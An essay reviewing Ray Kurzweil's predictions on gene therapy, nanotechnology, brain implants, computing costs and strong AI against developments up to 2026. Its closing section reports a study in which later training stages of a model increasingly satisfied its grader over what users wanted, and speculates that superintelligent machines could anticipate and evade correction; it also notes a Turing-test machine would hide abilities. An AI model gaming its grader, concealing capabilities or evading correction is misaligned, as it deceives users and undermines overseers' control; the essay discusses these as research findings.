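The record so far supports Smart. The approved gene therapies treat disease or restore functions that most people already have, such as hearing or normal blood clotting, and none makes a healthy person stronger or cleverer. The defences he mentions are also real obstacles. The immune system learns to recognise the viruses that carry genes into the body, which makes it difficult to give a second dose.

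Smart's phrase "well defended" also referred to social custom, and drug regulation is a good example. BioInsights' *Industry Insights* (2026) reports that the company uniQure had hoped to seek approval for a Huntington's disease gene therapy by comparing early trial results with data on patients outside the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead strongly recommended a randomised trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine complains of a "string of surprising" rejections and delays in its *Q1 2026 Sector Snapshot* (2026), though as an industry body it has an interest in faster approval.

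Twenty years is too short a time to show whether biology has fixed limits or merely changes slowly, and a treatment that slowed ageing would prove Smart wrong. He and Kurzweil also disagree less than they seem to, since Kurzweil's article quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that people who rely on improved biology will always be "second-class robots". A delay in nanotechnology would therefore weaken Kurzweil's case more than slow progress in biology would.

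### Small parts and molecular assemblers

Kurzweil predicted that most electronics and many machines would have nanoscale parts by the 2020s, which has partly come true. Advanced computer chips have features far smaller than 100 nanometres. However, the "3 nanometres" in the name of a manufacturing process is a marketing label, and neighbouring transistor gates on such chips are still more than 40 nanometres apart. Mechanical parts have shrunk less. The moving parts in a phone's motion sensor, for example, are typically measured in micrometres (1 micrometre is 1,000 nanometres).

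Kurzweil's hopes for nanoparticles have also come partly true. Fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres across carry the COVID-19 vaccines into cells and patisiran, the first RNA-interference drug, to the liver. Kurzweil also mentioned a proposal to send gold particles to a tumour and heat them with infrared light. In a pilot study published in 2019, doctors tried this with gold-coated particles on 16 men with prostate cancer and completed the treatment in 15. All these particles are useful because of their chemistry and size. They have no motors or computers, and they move passively with the blood.

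There has been far less progress toward a molecular assembler. In 2017, chemists at the University of Manchester described a molecule of about 150 atoms that could move another molecule between two sites to produce any one of four versions of it, depending on the chemical instructions they added. This machine is programmable, but it makes only slight variations on a single product in a flask of solvent, while the assembler Kurzweil described would make almost any physical object.

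The book's forecast of "full" molecular nanotechnology around 2025 did not come true, and the article's forecast of "breakthroughs" by then is too vague to score. Kurzweil's claim that the effects will be "widespread and obvious" by the mid to late 2020s is not yet due. It could come true in a limited sense through chips and vaccines, but not through assemblers making cheap goods that would end poverty.

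### Medical nanobots

Researchers have built very small robots, but none yet with both the size and the abilities Kurzweil had in mind. In December 2025, teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented a swimming robot with its own computer, temperature sensor and solar cells. It can follow a program and respond to what it senses without outside control. At about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, it is barely visible to the naked eye, but it still has more than 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell (about 90 cubic micrometres) and could not fit through a capillary. It also needs light for power, and its makers tested it in liquid in a laboratory, not in people.

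A team at ETH Zurich came closer to medical use in November 2025 with a magnetic capsule for delivering drugs to blocked blood vessels or tumours. The capsule is up to about two millimetres across. It contains iron oxide, which lets magnets outside the body steer it, and tantalum, which lets doctors follow it on X-rays. When it arrives, a magnetic field heats it until its gel shell dissolves and releases the drug. The team tested it in models of human blood vessels, in pigs and in a sheep. The capsule is a promising way to target drugs, but it does not operate autonomously.

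In 2024, researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden folded DNA into a structure that exposes a cell-killing pattern of molecules only in acidic surroundings, such as those around a tumour. It slowed the growth of breast tumours in mice by up to 70%. The device is small enough that Kurzweil could reasonably call it a nanobot, but all it does is expose those molecules in response to acidity, whereas the article's nanobots would talk to one another, repair DNA and rewire the brain. Researchers have yet to combine such a small size with that range of abilities.

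### Brain implants and virtual reality

Kurzweil expected nanobots to expand people's minds around 2030, so this forecast is not yet due. Existing brain implants use electrodes instead. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes one with 1,024 electrodes on threads that a surgical robot inserts into the brain. Since the first operation in January 2024, people with paralysis have used it to control computers by thought. In another trial, researchers at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to turn the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease into text with up to 97% accuracy.

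These implants greatly help patients by restoring abilities lost to illness or injury, but they do not add memory or let people download skills. Kurzweil wanted to supplement the brain's 100 trillion connections, and a thousand electrodes can record from only a minute fraction of its neurons. Few healthy people are also likely to want an implant that requires brain surgery.

Virtual reality also falls short of the article's forecast. Consumer headsets that went on sale in 2016 provide convincing sight and sound, and users can take on any body in a virtual world, which fits the book's forecast for the 2010s fairly well. But in the article, Kurzweil predicted that virtual reality in the 2020s would engage all the senses through signals supplied from within the nervous system. Today's controllers and gloves imitate touch crudely, and devices for smell and taste remain curiosities.

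This forecast is not due until the end of 2029, but its date has already slipped once. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil expected a fully convincing tactile environment to be widely available by 2019. All of Armstrong's volunteers who judged that prediction marked it false.

### Kurzweil's new dates

In 2005, Kurzweil expected the first nanobot additions to the brain in the 2020s. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he postpones this to the 2030s, when he expects nanobots to connect people's brains to computers over the internet. He still dates the Singularity to 2045.

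He also predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. People who reached it would, on average, stop getting closer to death from ageing, though they could still die in accidents. In interviews around the book's publication he placed it in the early 2030s, and in an October 2025 lecture at MIT he said 2032. He expects it to come first for people who look after their health and have access to the newest treatments.

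Kurzweil says that progress already gives people back about four months for each year they live. National figures for Japanese women and for Americans show less than one month. The people he has in mind may be doing better than average, but even starting from his four months, the yearly gain would have to triple to a full year by 2032.

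## Machine intelligence since 2006

AI has advanced much faster since 2006 than the nanobots and molecular assemblers that Kurzweil expected to help create it. His date of 2029 for strong AI no longer looks eccentric, but engineers have made this progress using different methods from the ones he described.

### How much computing a brain needs

To estimate the brain's capacity, Kurzweil takes a small part of it whose function engineers have already reproduced, counts the calculations their program needs, and scales the number up to the whole brain. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gives three estimates of this kind:

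- **Sight:** One layer of the retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. From his work on robot vision, Hans Moravec thought each detection would take a computer about 100 instructions, or 10<sup>9</sup> a second in all. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the neurons in that layer, which gives about 10<sup>14</sup> cps.
- **Hearing:** The engineer Lloyd Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10<sup>11</sup> cps. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10<sup>14</sup>.
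- **Movement:** A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which coordinates the muscles, needed about 10<sup>8</sup> cps. At the same rate, 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would need 10<sup>15</sup>.

Kurzweil then adopts 10<sup>16</sup> to be cautious. The agreement between the three estimates gives them some support, but all of them come from perception and movement, the functions that scientists understood best. Nobody had reproduced a region that handles language or reasoning, and such regions might need more computing per neuron. Kurzweil answers that even a thousandfold underestimate would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, which is true only if computing power per dollar doubles about every ten months.

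His forecast for supercomputers was accurate. In the book he expected one to reach 10<sup>16</sup> cps early in the 2010s, and in May 2010 he said it would happen "by next year" (Cohen, *An interview with Ray Kurzweil*, 2010). According to TOP500's *November 2011* (2011), a ranking of the world's fastest machines, Japan's K Computer was the first to pass that speed, with 1.05 × 10<sup>16</sup>. It was no more intelligent than its predecessors, which bears out Kurzweil's warning that hardware is not enough.

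### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil's forecast for cheap computers was less successful. From the trend alone, he expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by 2025. He brought this forward to about 2020 because specialised chips could do repetitive calculations a thousand times more cheaply and people could borrow the idle capacity of other computers over the internet.

The specialised chips did arrive. Graphics processors, first developed for video games, do thousands of simple calculations at once, and AI programs consist largely of such calculations. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 is one of the fastest that consumers can buy, and a standard model cost $5,090 in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026).

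The chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so the chip can process far more of them. Combining that price with Nvidia's published speeds gives these figures:

| Precision | One card (cps) | $1,000 worth (cps) | Short of 10<sup>16</sup> by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 31,000 |
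| 32-bit | 1.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 490 |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 30 |
| 4-bit, if the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero | 3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 15 |

Kurzweil's forecast therefore failed at every numerical precision. It also failed in 2020, when $1,000 bought about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second at 32-bit precision, based on the list price of Nvidia's RTX 3080.

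Precision does matter for his lower estimates of the brain's computing power. At 4 bits, $1,000 now buys more than the 10<sup>14</sup> cps that Moravec's method gives, but at 32 bits it buys only a fifth of that. Kurzweil never says how precise a "calculation" has to be, and neither precision is clearly the right one. TOP500 ranks supercomputers by 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need, whereas many AI programs work almost as well with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

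A shortage has made the result look worse. The card cost about $2,000 at its launch in 2025, according to Club386's *Regular Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 cards sail beyond $5,090*, and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose by 35% in three months. At the launch price, $1,000 would buy 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cps on the most generous count, about a sixth of the predicted figure.

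One expensive card is a poor guide to a long trend, but Kurzweil's own figures also show slower growth than he expected. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. If computing per dollar had doubled every year, as he expected in 2005, it would have grown about 260,000-fold. His calculation for 2045 requires the doubling time to fall below a year, but it has lengthened. If computing per dollar doubles every 16 months from now on, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>16</sup> cps in about 2032 on the most generous count and in the late 2030s at 32-bit precision.

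The delay in reaching a $1,000 computer with the processing power of a human brain did not hold AI back, because companies spent billions of dollars filling data centres with many thousands of chips. Kurzweil was right that AI would need enormous amounts of computing, but the price of a personal computer was a poor guide to AI's progress.

### Scanning brains and reading the Web

Kurzweil expected engineers to create the software for machine intelligence by copying the operating principles of each region of the brain. Nanobots in the brain's capillaries would provide the data by recording nearby neurons and connections and sending the results by radio to computers outside the body.

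In the book, Kurzweil discusses a serious obstacle, the tightly packed cells that keep most substances in the blood out of the brain. A robot would have to be about 20 nanometres across to slip between them, which is too small to do much. He suggests a larger robot could stay in the capillary and push a thin arm through its wall. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so an arm 50 micrometres long would be enough.

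Engineers built today's large language models without any of this. They begin with a network of simple units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of random strength. They give it text, much of it from the Web, and have it predict the next word or part of a word. A program then adjusts the connections slightly to make the correct answer more likely. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these improve its predictions. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

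The brain supplied the rough idea of a network that learns by changing its connections, but that idea is much older than Kurzweil's forecast. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt's single-layer network could recognise printed letters, but it failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought more layers would solve the problem, but he died in 1971 before he could test this. Kurzweil says networks with many layers became practical only in the mid-2010s, when computing became cheap enough. This supports his earlier emphasis on hardware but not his emphasis on brain scanning.

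Kurzweil's 2006 article mentions the material that later made language models possible. He writes that as human knowledge "migrates to the Web", machines will get better at reading, understanding and combining it. He gives this as a reason why AI would surpass people, but does not recognise that the same material could be used to build it.

Kurzweil called machine intelligence human because he expected it to come from human civilisation and to be based on a working copy of the brain. Language models come from human civilisation more literally than he could have expected, since they learn from what people have written, but engineers did not base them on a working copy of the brain.

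### Brain mapping in 2025 and 2026

Neuroscientists have made great progress by cutting up dead tissue, a method Kurzweil mentioned in 2005 but considered less powerful than nanobots. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers first recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed these with electron microscopes. To trace the neurons from one slice to the next, they used AI, which Kurzweil had expected brain maps to produce.

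Other teams have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly (about 140,000 neurons) and a cubic millimetre of human cortex (roughly a millionth of a human brain). In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. They built it from databases of cell types and wiring rather than from a scan of one animal. It ran on Fugaku, the successor to the K Computer. Fugaku has about 40 times the computing power that Kurzweil allows for a human brain, but the simulated cortex still ran much more slowly than a real one.

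This is far from the models of the whole human brain that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s. According to AI Impacts, a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators, such as Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen, is how fast understanding of the brain will progress. Allen argued in 2011 that each step towards understanding the brain would make the next one harder. So far, Allen has been closer to the truth about neuroscience, but progress in AI turned out not to depend on it.

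### Hall's order and Hall's timing

Kurzweil told J. Storrs Hall that he was the only reviewer to call Kurzweil's 1999 book too conservative. In his 2006 commentary, Hall made the same complaint about Kurzweil's AI predictions, arguing that AI would arrive "well before" nanotechnology made it possible to scan a brain neuron by neuron.

Hall was right that AI would come before nanotechnology. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology a few years before strong AI, but it is now many years behind. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, while nobody has a nanobot that can scan a brain. The maps of dead brain tissue show individual neurons, but they cover too little of the human brain to have served as a blueprint for AI.

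Hall's timing is harder to judge. He expected the breakthroughs in machine learning to take about a decade, which he put one or two decades ahead of Kurzweil's date of 2029. If he meant only the breakthroughs, he did well. In 2012, a network trained on labelled photographs easily beat older methods of recognising objects, and in 2017 a program taught itself to play the board game Go better than any human. But if he meant strong AI, he was too early. His range would then be 2009 to 2019, and in 2019 the best language models could write only a few coherent paragraphs.

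### Is 2029 still plausible?

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the terms in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges exchange text messages with the computer and three people, spending two hours on each. The computer must then do two things:

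- convince at least two of the judges that it is human
- score as high a median rank for humanness as at least two of the three people.

This adds up to 24 hours of conversation in each trial. A session includes at least three trials, though the terms do not specify how many the computer has to win.

Nobody has published a Turing test this demanding. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported the best-known recent test in 2025. Each participant chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of young person, but only a little over a third of the time without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

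A perfect imitation would win about half the time, so in its best role GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the humans did. But that test lasted five minutes, while the bet requires two hours, and the bet's judges could include experts who know how to expose a machine. Kurzweil expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In September 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put his chance of winning at 85% (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

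The test has also become a worse measure of intelligence. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil points out that a program would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because instant answers to hard mathematical problems would give it away. This problem now applies to real systems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. AI has since solved research problems that professional mathematicians had left open.

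AI is much less dominant in ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects, and later models have done far better.

Even the best agents still fall short on most projects, but most people would also fail most of them, since each requires a trained specialist. AI may therefore already meet the looser definition of strong AI in Kurzweil's interview summary, "at the human level". It does not yet meet the article's definition, thinking ability that exceeds that of humans, unless only its strongest fields count. The forecast is not yet due, and three more years at anything like the recent pace would probably be enough for it to come true.

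### What forecasters expect now

In 2024, Kurzweil kept both his dates, 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity, but he changed what he expects to happen in 2045. He had predicted a billionfold growth in machine intelligence, and he now says people will expand their own minds "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers. The new prediction depends more heavily on brain implants, where progress has been slow.

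Others expect something like strong AI around 2029, though they define it differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could arrive around 2030. He suggests testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few humans could pass this test, so it is a much higher standard than the Turing test.

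Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a lower standard for AGI. His "minimal AGI" can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can, and for years he put the chance that it would arrive by 2028 at about 50%. It could arrive by then even if a machine that met Hassabis's standard took another decade.

In 2025, the researcher Ege Erdil argued that AI was probably still decades away from doing all the work people do remotely. A machine could pass the Turing test long before it could do all that work, so Erdil's view is compatible with Kurzweil's date for the test. His view is much harder to reconcile with the article's claim that AI will exceed human thinking by about 2029.

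### "By its nature cannot be controlled"

Kurzweil warns in the article that people can at least try to manage nanotechnology, "but superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled". He explains why only in the book, from which the sentence is taken almost unchanged. A nanobot could be made unable to copy itself without codes from a central computer, but an intelligent machine could find a way around any such barrier. He concludes that there will be "no absolute protection" against strong AI.

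Kurzweil's remedy in the book is to let AI develop gradually in an open market, where customers have to accept each step. He thinks AI will then reflect human values because it will be part of people's bodies and brains. In the interview summary, he also says that the defence against a dangerous AI would be "a yet more intelligent AI". This leaves the problem unsolved, because people would then have to trust the second AI.

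Hall pointed out in 2006 that Kurzweil "finesses" the danger by assuming engineers will model AI on human brains, complete with human morals. Hall thought this would be wise but expected someone to find a shortcut. He wrote that companies already relied on software no manager understood, and that it would be a short step to a system that made better decisions than the managers, judged by profit alone.

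Engineers did find a shortcut, though it was less alien than Hall feared. Language models learn a good deal about what people value because they are trained on human writing. But that writing also includes plenty of deceit and cruelty, and a model can describe human morals accurately without following them.

In 2010 Cohen quoted the sentence to Kurzweil and asked why anyone should want strong AI if nobody could make it safe. Kurzweil replied that nobody was going to build it in a laboratory and "unleash it on the world". He said that by 2035 people and machines would be so mixed that nobody could send the humans to one side of a room and the machines to the other. They would form one civilisation and argue about values as people do now.

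This answer relies on humans merging with machines, which has not happened. More than a billion people use AI, but through screens, and it runs in data centres that belong to a few companies. These companies train each new model privately and then release it, which is fairly close to the picture Kurzweil rejected. Even a successful merger might not help, because people could still use their enhanced minds to harm others.

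Research from July 2026 gives some support to his worry. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of one model from successive stages of its training. They taught each version that the program grading it rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader rewarded, so training had made the model better at satisfying whatever scored it, even when people wanted something else.

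OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so people could still correct the system in that case. Kurzweil's sentence is about machines much cleverer than their makers, and such machines might anticipate a correction and avoid it.
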